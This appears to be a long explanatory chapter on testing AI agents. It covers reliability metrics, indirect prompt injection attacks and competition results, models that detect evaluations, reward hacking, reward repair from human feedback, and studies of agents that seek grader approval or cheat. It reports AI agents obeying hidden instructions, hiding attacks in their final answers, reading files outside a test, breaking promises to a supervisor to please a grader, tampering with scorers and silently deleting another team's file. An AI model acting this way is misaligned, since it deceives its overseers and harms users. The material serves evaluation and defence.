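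Two agents with the same accuracy can differ widely on this scale. Suppose one always completes the same 8 tickets out of 10 and fails the other 2, while the second completes each ticket in 8 runs out of 10. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0.36. The operator can route the first agent's two difficult tickets to a person. With the second agent, any ticket may go wrong, and the chance that it completes a given ticket five times in a row is only 33%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five tries is 99.97%, so a benchmark that counts the best of several attempts would give it an almost perfect score.

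Testing an agent with only a few runs inflates its score on average. If the true value of p is 0.5, the true score is 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and the average score over many five-run tests is 0.2. If p is 0.8, the true score is 0.36, but five-run tests average 0.49. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

An agent can also reach the same result by different routes, which makes its work harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues compare how often each type of action occurs in different runs, and separately compare the order of the actions. If the assistant reads the ticket, checks the records and books a visit in one run, and swaps the first two steps in another, the runs match perfectly on the first measure. They score only one third on the second, because turning one sequence into the other takes two edits and each sequence has three actions.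 The researchers also measure how much cost, time and the number of calls vary between runs.

The remaining measures cover predictability and safety. For predictability, the agent rates its confidence after each task, and the testers compare the ratings with the results. For safety, they multiply the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule by the average severity of those violations, and subtract the product from 1. An assistant that makes an unauthorized change of the highest severity in 1% of tickets still scores 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall score.

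### What the reliability tests found

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model five times on each of 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

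Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in an earlier run, and the types of action they took varied less between runs than the order did. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

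Most models coped well with injected faults and altered interfaces, but rewording a request still lowered the accuracy of many of them. This is odd, because a timeout, unlike a paraphrase, is a real obstacle. The choice of tests may partly explain the pattern. The researchers note that their faults and format changes cover only part of what agents meet in practice, so scores near the maximum may mean that the changes were too mild, perhaps comparable to Q1 in the earlier shift tests.

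Recent models state confidence levels that match their actual success rates better than those of earlier models. On GAIA, however, their confidence is no better at separating successes from failures, and for some of the newest models it is worse. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds in 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the operator decide which tasks to check.

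Newer models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

An earlier audit of the benchmark had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The agents' accuracy and calibration both looked considerably better on these tasks. If an answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task correctly and is confident in its answer looks overconfident. Testers who see an unexpected failure should therefore read the transcript before blaming the agent.

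The results come from only two benchmarks, each with a single harness, and another language model judged the safety violations. Small differences between models on τ-bench mean little because it has only 26 tasks, so solving one more or one fewer changes the accuracy of a single pass by almost four points.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to talk the agent into breaking the operator's rules, as when a technician argues the maintenance assistant into ordering parts without approval. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the agent will read while working for somebody else. For example, a stranger could send an e-mail that leads the assistant to raise a room's temperature limit when someone asks it to summarize the inbox. The stranger doesn't need an account, and the person who asked for the summary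 may never notice.

A threat model for such attacks specifies which material the attacker can write to, what they know about the agent, how many attempts they get, and which action counts as a success. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that make the agent take that action.

Gray Swan, a security company, ran two large public competitions in partnership with government AI institutes and model developers to measure how vulnerable agents are to attack. Participants won prizes for successfully attacking agents whose model names were hidden. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the first competition, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the second.

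| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, four of them in a trial round left out of the results |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attacks allowed | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| What counts as success | The agent violates a policy | In most scenarios, the agent takes the harmful action and its final answer doesn't reveal it |

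In 2025, participants found successful attacks against every model in every scenario. Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material the agent reads, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised transaction, at 36.8% against 4.2%. An operator who tests an assistant only by typing hostile requests into it would miss the attacks that succeed more often.

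In 2026, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools (4.8% of attempts), followed by agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

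More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scores on a difficult science test and attack success was −0.31, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often. The relationship was equally weak in the 2025 competition.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A tester with a limited budget gets more from a few attacks that broke a robust model than from many that broke a weak one.

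Many attacks failed when rerun, even against the model they had originally broken. Some had presumably succeeded by luck the first time, and selecting attacks by a single success favours lucky ones. Testers should run each attack several times, as they do with ordinary tasks.

### Why rates from different contests don't compare

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall attack success rate of 12.7% for 2025. This figure counts successes per user session, and a session could contain many attempts, so it isn't comparable with the 2026 rate of 3.2%, which is successes divided by attempts. Per attempt, the 2025 rate was about 3.4%.

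The success rate in the 2026 competition is also ambiguous, because participants could try an attack, look at the agent's reply, and ask for a judgement only if it looked promising. They submitted 67,634 attempts for judging, and 12.8% of these succeeded. The success rates in the two contests are therefore either almost the same or differ by a factor of four, depending on the denominator used.

Even per-attempt rates measure different things. The 2026 contest generally counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final answer also concealed it. About 16% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the harmful action, and roughly half of those also concealed the attack, which gives the published 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about a quarter of the attempts that triggered the harmful action also concealed the attack, so its rate of harmful actions was around 2%, about four times its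 published rate. If an assistant can change a temperature limit, a harmful change does damage even when the final answer reports it.

Participants in the 2026 contest also knew more than real attackers do, because they saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their attack success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Some real attackers can adapt over several exchanges, which the contest did not allow.

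The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 varied more than ninefold depending on which attacks were used. It was 0.5% across all attempts in the competition, including clumsy ones, and 2.5% for the selected attacks in the rerun. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 4.7% for a single strong attack from another Gray Swan benchmark.

### How risk grows with repeated attempts

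The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeed 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rate would reach 38% with ten and over 99% with a hundred. The actual rate rises much less steeply because some scenarios are far easier to attack than others.

In an invented example, an attack attempt succeeds 10% of the time in half of the scenarios and 0.1% of the time in the other half, for an average of about 5%. After ten attempts at each scenario, an attacker has broken 65% of the easy scenarios and 1% of the hard ones, or 33% overall. After a hundred, the attacker has broken all of the easy scenarios and about 10% of the hard ones, or 55% overall. An agent that is equally vulnerable in every scenario could have the same success rate for one attempt, so testers should also report the share of scenarios with at least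 one success and the number of attempts allowed.

The success rate of repeated attacks also depends on the kind of task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and rose to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

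The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the deployment. An attacker can vary an e-mail daily or send it to a thousand inboxes at almost no cost. An alarm that blocks a sender after two suspicious messages may therefore protect the maintenance assistant better than halving each message's chance of success.

### System cards from autumn 2026

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports results on a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the rate was 6.5% against its predecessor, Fable 5, and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer. Most other models had rates between 24%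 and 53%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models with their standard blocking filters on, and it was unclear which safeguards the other models had, so the comparison is not quite even.

Fixed attack sets share the weakness of old attackers in the Go experiments, and Anthropic warns that they can give a false sense of security. It therefore added tests with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks by trial and error. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1. In the coding and screen tests, the safeguards are probes that check tool output for injected instructions before the model acts on it. The browser test also uses a filter on the agent's own actions.

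| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a screen, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
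| Web browser, attacks made against an older model | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The 0.1% and 56.87% figures are for the same product. The stronger attacker had trained for longer, on more varied attacks, and on the same scenarios used in the test, so Anthropic considers the test with this attacker a stress test rather than a forecast. The safeguards cut successful attempts by more than three quarters but protected only two of the 38 scenarios that had been broken. A reduction of that size makes little difference to an attacker who has 200 attempts.

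The stronger attacker also reversed which of two models looked safer. The earlier attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Claude Opus 5, a lower rate than on Fable 5.1, but the stronger one succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts on Opus 5, far more than on Fable 5.1.

Almost all the successful coding attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers when a filter for cybersecurity risks blocks a request. In the stronger test, this happened in about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but these were only the requests the filter let through, so they are not a random sample of attacks. An operator has to test the whole product, including any model that answers in place of the main one.

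Gray Swan also found that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. Logging the actual configuration of every run would catch such an error sooner.

Results for later releases agree with these but are less detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But in the tests of misuse without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated, so a model that resists hidden instructions from a stranger may still comply with harmful requests from its user. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 resists such commands better than before. Anthropic's *Introducing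 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the release of Fable 5.1's successor to 9 November, only ten weeks after the detailed results above.

Comparing results across developers is harder still. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connections to outside services and reported a robustness score, where higher is better. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, published a month later, reported attack success rates, where lower is better. The rate for its browser agent was 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The 31.5% also cannot be compared with the 2.64% for Fable 5.1 in the table, because those two models were tested in different browser environments.

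### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested, which developers call evaluation awareness. The clues may include an implausible company name or an inbox with six e-mails and a password in plain view. If the agent then behaves more carefully than it would after deployment, the test underestimates how often it will fail.

Researchers check two places for signs that a model is aware of being tested. The first is its written reasoning, which may mention a test or a grader. Such mentions are called verbalised awareness and are easy to count. The second is the model's internal activations, which may show awareness that it does not put into words. Counting only the written mentions therefore gives a lower limit on how often the model is aware of being tested.

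Recent measurements found both verbalised and unverbalised evaluation awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which it did not always verbalise. At the end of that month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalised awareness significantly more than earlier models. In September, an analysis again found unverbalised awareness in Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. During training, Mythos 5.1 wrote remarks about a grader more often in coding tasks than in alignment tasks, and its rate in coding tasks was similar to that of Opus 5 on matched tasks.

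Written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could control the content of its reasoning better than all but one of the company's earlier models, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, a transcript that never mentions a test is weaker evidence that the model did not recognize one.

An agent that knows it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. Anthropic saw little sign that Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperformed in tests. However, Anthropic's internal tests have missed other problems. An outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside a test's closed environment, and then that Fable 5 had used the same weakness. An agent that can look outside its test environment may also discover that it is being tested.

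More realistic scenarios give the agent fewer clues that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes alignment tests with longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. Records of ordinary use also help, because nobody staged them. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, which included some test runs.

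The operator of the data centre can measure the effect of realism by writing each scenario in two versions. In an invented example, 400 scenarios test whether the maintenance assistant changes a temperature limit without permission. One version of each has a made-up company and a tidy inbox, and the other uses real tickets with the names replaced. The assistant breaks the rule in 4 of the artificial versions and 12 of the realistic ones. Two scenarios produce a violation in both versions, two in only the artificial version and ten in only the realistic one. If realism made no difference, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur about 4% of the time. This is enough reason for the operator to repeat the comparison with new scenarios and, until then, to use 3% as the working failure rate instead of 1%.

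## Using human feedback to correct the reward

An agent can fail because it has not learned to earn its reward, or because the reward itself is wrong. More training may help in the first case, but if the reward leaves out something the operator cares about, more training makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

A written reward is only a proxy for what its designers want. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores highly on the proxy through behaviour they do not want. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how reward hacking depends on the agent's ability. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards and scored them separately on a "true" reward that represented the designers' aim. Five of the proxies led to misaligned behaviour. Agents with larger networks or longer training often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than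 weaker agents. In four cases, the behaviour changed suddenly and the true reward dropped sharply once the agent passed some level of ability. Good behaviour from a small pilot agent is therefore weak evidence that the same reward is safe for a larger one.

In one of their environments, self-driving cars join a motorway among human drivers. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy is the mean speed of all vehicles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars are on the motorway and 5 are on the slip road. If everyone merges, all 25 drive at 22 metres per second. If a self-driving car blocks the slip road, 20 cars drive at 30 and 5 stand still, for a mean of 24. The agent therefore gets a higher reward for blocking the slip road, even though the 5 cars there never finish their journeys.

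Another of Pan and colleagues' agents sets lockdown rules during a COVID-19 epidemic. Its proxy reward covers health and the economy but not the political damage from restrictions, so the agent keeps strict rules in force even when few people are infected. A third agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, but a later study of the same task swapped the two. The simulator doesn't determine which reward is the true one, so a person has to decide.

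### Telling a wrong reward from poor learning

A simple check is to compare the proxy return of the failed run with that of an acceptable run under the same conditions. If the failed run has the lower return, the agent missed reward it could have earned. If it has the higher return, the proxy gives more reward for the failure than for acceptable behaviour.

On the cooling agent's hypothetical bad day, when six thermometers reached 35 °C, the return was −1,008. The existing controller saves nothing by definition, so its return is 0 if it keeps the room below 27 °C. The proxy ranks the two runs correctly, and training on more hot days with load surges may fix the problem.

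Suppose the room's thermometers hang at mid-height. During a busy two hours, the agent runs the fans so slowly that cold air no longer reaches the servers on the top shelves. All 60 readings stay below 27 °C, so the heat penalty is zero. The agent saves 12 kilowatt-hours and earns a return of 12. In another run, from the more cautious policy, cold air reaches every server and the return is 10. The proxy reward is therefore higher for the run that damages servers. The operator's 32 °C rule doesn't detect the problem either, because it uses the same thermometers. An engineer notices it in the servers' own temperature logs.

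The check can wrongly suggest that the reward is faulty when the agent only needs more training. Some untried way of running the room might be acceptable and also score 14, and a better-trained agent would then stop starving the top shelves. Testers can investigate by saving the policy at several stages of training and plotting the proxy return alongside a measure not used in training, such as the highest server temperature. If the servers get hotter as the proxy return rises, further training is unlikely to help.

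When no independent measure exists, Pan and colleagues suggest comparing the new policy's behaviour with that of a trusted one. The comparison can flag unusual behaviour, but hacks and real improvements both differ from what the trusted policy does, so a person has to look at the flagged runs to tell them apart.

### From choices to numbers

An operator may not know how many kilowatt-hours a cool top shelf is worth, but can usually say which of two runs is better. To turn such choices into a reward, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers run A to run B depends on the difference between their returns:

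P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

R is the return under the reward the model is fitting. If A and B have equal returns, the predicted chance that an operator prefers A is 0.5. In the invented example, R(A) is 12 and R(B) is 10, so the predicted chance is σ(2) = 0.88. But the operators prefer B. If a correction lowers A's return by 4, to 8, the predicted chance falls to σ(−2) = 0.12.

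The fitting procedure finds such corrections by minimising a loss, which for each pair is

loss = −ln P(the run that the person chose)

Before the correction, the model gave B a chance of 0.12, for a loss of 2.13. Afterwards, it gave B a chance of 0.88, for a loss of 0.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in returns fell from 0.88 to 0.12, so a pair changes the reward most when the model gets it badly wrong, and less as the prediction improves.

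In practice, a neural network assigns a reward to every step, and the return is the sum of these rewards, with or without discounting. The −4 for run A might come from eight steps of −0.5 each, when the fans were slow and the servers were busy. Because the network links the penalty to those conditions, the penalty also applies to other days when they occur, including days that nobody has judged.

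Comparisons give information only about differences between returns, so adding 100 to both returns doesn't change the preference the formula predicts. Changing the units does. Daily returns of 144 and 140 give a predicted preference of 98% for the first day, but if the operator counted energy in megawatt-hours, the same two days would give almost exactly 50%. Developers therefore have to put the proxy on a sensible scale before they combine it with people's choices.

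### Editing, replacing or repairing the reward

Designers usually correct the reward by hand. They change a weight or add a term, retrain the agent, watch what it does and try again. Raising the cooling agent's heat penalty from 2 to 7 would not protect the top shelves, because the penalty multiplies measured excess heat and the thermometers register none there. The operator has to understand the hack well enough to write a new term for it, and the next agent may find a different gap in the reward.

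Language models can now write many candidate rewards, so the designer has to choose among them. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copy a partly trained agent, train each copy briefly under a different candidate, and score all the copies with the same task measure. On a simulated robot arm that opens a cabinet, rankings made early in training were unreliable, partly because a weak agent may not reach the states in which the candidates differ. A designer who compares candidates too early may therefore discard the right one. The best reward also changed during training. Starting with a reward for partial progress and then switching to one closer to the real task gave a final success score of 0.163, compared with 0.022 for using the task reward throughout.

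The second option is to discard the written reward and learn a new one entirely from people's comparisons of runs. Paul Christiano and colleagues described a widely used version in 2017, which trains several reward networks and has people compare the pairs of runs on which the networks disagree most. This avoids the designer's mistakes but also discards what the designer got right. The cooling operator, for example, would need many comparisons just to teach the networks that electricity costs money.

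Reward repair keeps the written reward and uses human feedback to learn only a correction to it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) call their version Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They expect it to need fewer human comparisons than learning a whole reward from scratch, because a written reward that produces terrible behaviour may be wrong about only a few situations.

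### How Preference-Based Reward Repair works

The corrected reward is the original proxy plus a learned term g:

r_new(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where s is the state, a the action and s′ the next state. The method also needs a reference policy, which supplies runs for comparison.

1. Set g to zero and train a policy on the proxy.
2. Run this policy for k episodes and the reference policy for k episodes.
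3. Ask people to compare every run of one policy with every run of the other, which makes k² comparisons.
4. Add the answers to those from earlier rounds, and train g afresh on all of them.
5. Train a new policy on the corrected reward and go back to step 2.

The loss for g has three terms:

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁·L⁺ + λ₂·L⁻

- L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss above, computed with the corrected reward. It makes the correction fit people's choices.
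- L⁺ covers the pairs that the original proxy already ranks as people do. It is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)², where g(τ) is the total correction to run τ, so it discourages any change to these runs.
- L⁻ covers the pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly. It is the average of g(τ)² for the preferred run only, so it discourages raising that run's reward but puts no penalty on lowering the other's.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 10 divided by the number of pairs that the proxy ranks correctly. As that number grows, the penalties shrink and people's choices have more influence on the correction.

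For the two cooling runs, three different corrections fit the operators' choice equally well.

| Correction | Return of A | Return of B | Chance of preferring A | L⁻ for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower A by 4 | 8 | 10 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Lower A by 2, raise B by 2 | 10 | 12 | 0.12 | 4 |
| Raise B by 4 | 12 | 14 | 0.12 | 16 |

The correction can raise the reward for the behaviour in run B or lower it for the behaviour in run A, and the choice affects what the agent tries next. Suppose the reference is the cautious policy that produced run B. The agent learns to copy that policy if the correction raises the reward for B's behaviour. Lowering the reward for A's behaviour leaves all other rewards unchanged, so the agent moves on to whatever the proxy rates next highest. Lowering the reward suits proxies that are too optimistic, meaning they give some behaviour too much reward and none too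 little. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues believe most known cases of reward hacking involve proxies of this kind.

The approach can also stop at a policy that is better than the reference but not the best one available. Suppose the agent next slows all the fans evenly, which scores 11 on the proxy. The operators prefer this to the reference run, and it also has the higher proxy score, so the method changes nothing. But a better plan may exist, such as cooling the room in advance with cheap night-time electricity. If that plan scores only 9, because the proxy counts kilowatt-hours and not their price, the agent may never try it.

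### Tests in four environments

The researchers tested PBRR in four simulated environments. Three come from Pan and colleagues' work, and the fourth is a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes.

| Task | Proxy reward | What the agent does to earn it | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Health and the economy, without political cost | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
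| Insulin dosing | Mainly the cost of treatment | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a conventional controller | 1,521 |
| Motorway merging | Mean speed of all vehicles | Blocks the slip road | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Tomatoes that look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

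They compared PBRR with five other methods. One collects no comparisons and optimises the proxy while keeping the agent close to the reference policy. Two learn a reward from scratch, one by the 2017 approach and the other while also keeping the agent close to the reference policy. The last two learn a correction, as PBRR does, but with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. One of these compares only runs of the current policy, and the other keeps the agent close to the reference policy. They scaled the results so that the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1.

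After two corrections, PBRR scored well above every other method on three tasks and matched the 2017 approach on the motorway task. By the end, it matched or beat every method on every task and always scored above the reference policy, which is hard for a method that stays close to a poor reference. PBRR kept up with or beat the others even when the reference policy had random weights, since the reference only has to provide a useful contrast. Several competing methods reached good scores in some rounds and lost them in the next, so an operator without access to the true reward would not know in which round to stop.

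The grid world shows why the other methods failed. In the 1,800 comparisons given to the method that learned from scratch, runs with more visits to tomatoes always won. The method therefore rewarded the agent for standing on a tomato square, and the agent stayed on one tomato instead of watering them all. The correction method that compared only its own runs began with an agent that headed for the sprinkler. Runs that passed a few tomatoes on the way won, so the method raised the reward for those tomatoes, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid.

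Both parts of PBRR contributed to its performance. When the researchers replaced its loss with the ordinary loss, scores fell and became unstable on all four tasks, because the new reward overvalued whatever the reference policy had done. When they used PBRR's loss in the other correction methods, those methods still needed more comparisons than PBRR, except on the motorway task.

### What the guarantee covers

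Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the policy stops changing between rounds, its expected true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The proof assumes that people never make mistakes and that they judge a run by its regret, meaning how much worse its decisions were than the best possible ones. It also assumes that they compare every run that either policy could produce, that the corrected reward fits every answer, and that training finds the best policy for that reward.

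If the cooling operator used the existing controller as the reference, this would mean a policy no worse than that controller. The theorem does not guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing. The experiments also depart from its assumptions, because the simulated judges made random errors and judged by return instead of regret, and each round included only a sample of the possible runs.

A second theorem covers a variant that sometimes explores with other pairs of policies. If the true return is a weighted sum of known features and people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the total shortfall over T rounds has a bound that grows roughly in proportion to √T. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore roughly halves the bound on the average shortfall per round. Finding the extra pairs is intractable for large neural networks, and the researchers did not use this variant in their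 experiments.

The experiments have other limits. A program compared the runs instead of people. It calculated each run's true return and drew the answer from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the method learned from judges who behaved as its own model assumes. At one minute per comparison, a round would take one person 6 hours for the motorway and 104 hours for the pandemic. The averages come from only three training runs per method. The researchers also chose settings such as network size using runs from a policy trained on the true reward, which an operator would not have.

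Longer training with the repaired reward gave equal or better results on the motorway and pandemic tasks, but performance on the insulin task eventually declined, as it does when an agent finds a new flaw in its reward to exploit. An operator who repairs a reward should keep monitoring the independent measure during any further training, and the retrained agent still has to go through the earlier tests.

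### Raters who make mistakes or disagree

The Bradley-Terry model allows for occasional slips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every operator thinks B is better but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. With many answers, the fitted chance of preferring A approaches 0.1, which corresponds to B's return being higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. The slips limit this difference, but the model still ranks B above A. Like random noise in the reward, they mostly increase the amount of data needed.

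Asking several people about the same pair reduces such errors. If each of three operators is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. With five operators, it is right 94% of the time. Two such operators agree on 68% of pairs, so testers can roughly estimate accuracy from the agreement rate even if nobody knows the right answers. They can measure slips directly by showing the same person the same pair again a week later.

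Adding more raters won't resolve real disagreement between them. If half the operators care most about the servers' lifetime and half about the electricity bill, they may split evenly over which of two runs is better. The returns fitted to their choices will then be equal, as if every operator were indifferent. Someone with the authority to decide has to set how much each aim counts.

Errors that all raters share are the most dangerous because a majority vote confirms them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* describes a learned reward as a mixture:

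r = α·q + (1 − α)·s

The 2026 paper uses q for true acceptability and s for a feature that raters reward although it does not matter in service. Suppose that the cooling operators judge runs from temperature charts and unconsciously favour smooth curves, with α = 0.7. A good run with a jagged chart (q = 0.9, s = 0.1) scores 0.66, while a mediocre run with a perfectly smooth chart (q = 0.6, s = 1) scores 0.72. The learned reward may predict acceptability well across ordinary runs, where smoothness varies little, but an agent that optimises it will produce unusually smooth charts, for which the prediction fails.

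How much of a run people see also affects their answers. After watching a full day, an operator can say that one run was worse but not which of the 288 steps made it worse. Short clips narrow that down, but people do not judge them just by adding up the rewards. One clip may show the agent cooling an already hot room as fast as possible, while another shows it letting a cool room warm up needlessly. The first has the lower return, but an operator may well prefer it because the agent made better decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research that found people's choices are closer to judgements based on regret, or how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones. For this reason they used full runs for most tasks, but they suspect that the difficulty of telling which steps made a run worse caused some of the noise in their results.

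### Agents that learn to please the grader

A language-model agent may learn what its grader rewards and aim for that instead of the task. The grader can be a person, another model or an automatic check. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, such an agent behaves just like one that shares their aims, so they can't distinguish the two with ordinary tests.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change what a model believes about its grader to test whether it seeks reward. They train two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy's documents imply that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's imply the reverse. Both copies are then given the same task, which they can complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the copy that believes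 the grader rewards finishing the task breaks the promise more often, the belief about the grader caused the difference.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
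| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They also planted harmless preferences in coding tasks, such as a preference for a particular kind of loop. The model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers as training went on, on average over 14 evaluations. Its choices changed little when the documents set two other parties against each other. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, training that taught it to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

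Højmark and colleagues instilled the beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. The o3 versions were not finished products, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Still, the result suggests that correcting a reward by penalising bad runs may teach an agent only what one particular grader dislikes, and the agent may then behave differently where it expects no grader.

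The invented maintenance assistant could run into this problem. If people compare only its closing reports, it can score well by writing reassuring reports about work it did not do. Raters should see the log of its tool calls and the state of the booking system as well as the report. Some comparisons should use tickets on which an engineer later checked the repair, so that raters don't favor a report just because it is polished.

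### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It scores 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, or crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

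| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but neighbouring ranks are uncertain. According to Faisal, the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. As with attack success rates, a low average can hide a scenario in which the agent always cheats, so an operator should look first at the scenarios most similar to the work it plans to give the agent.

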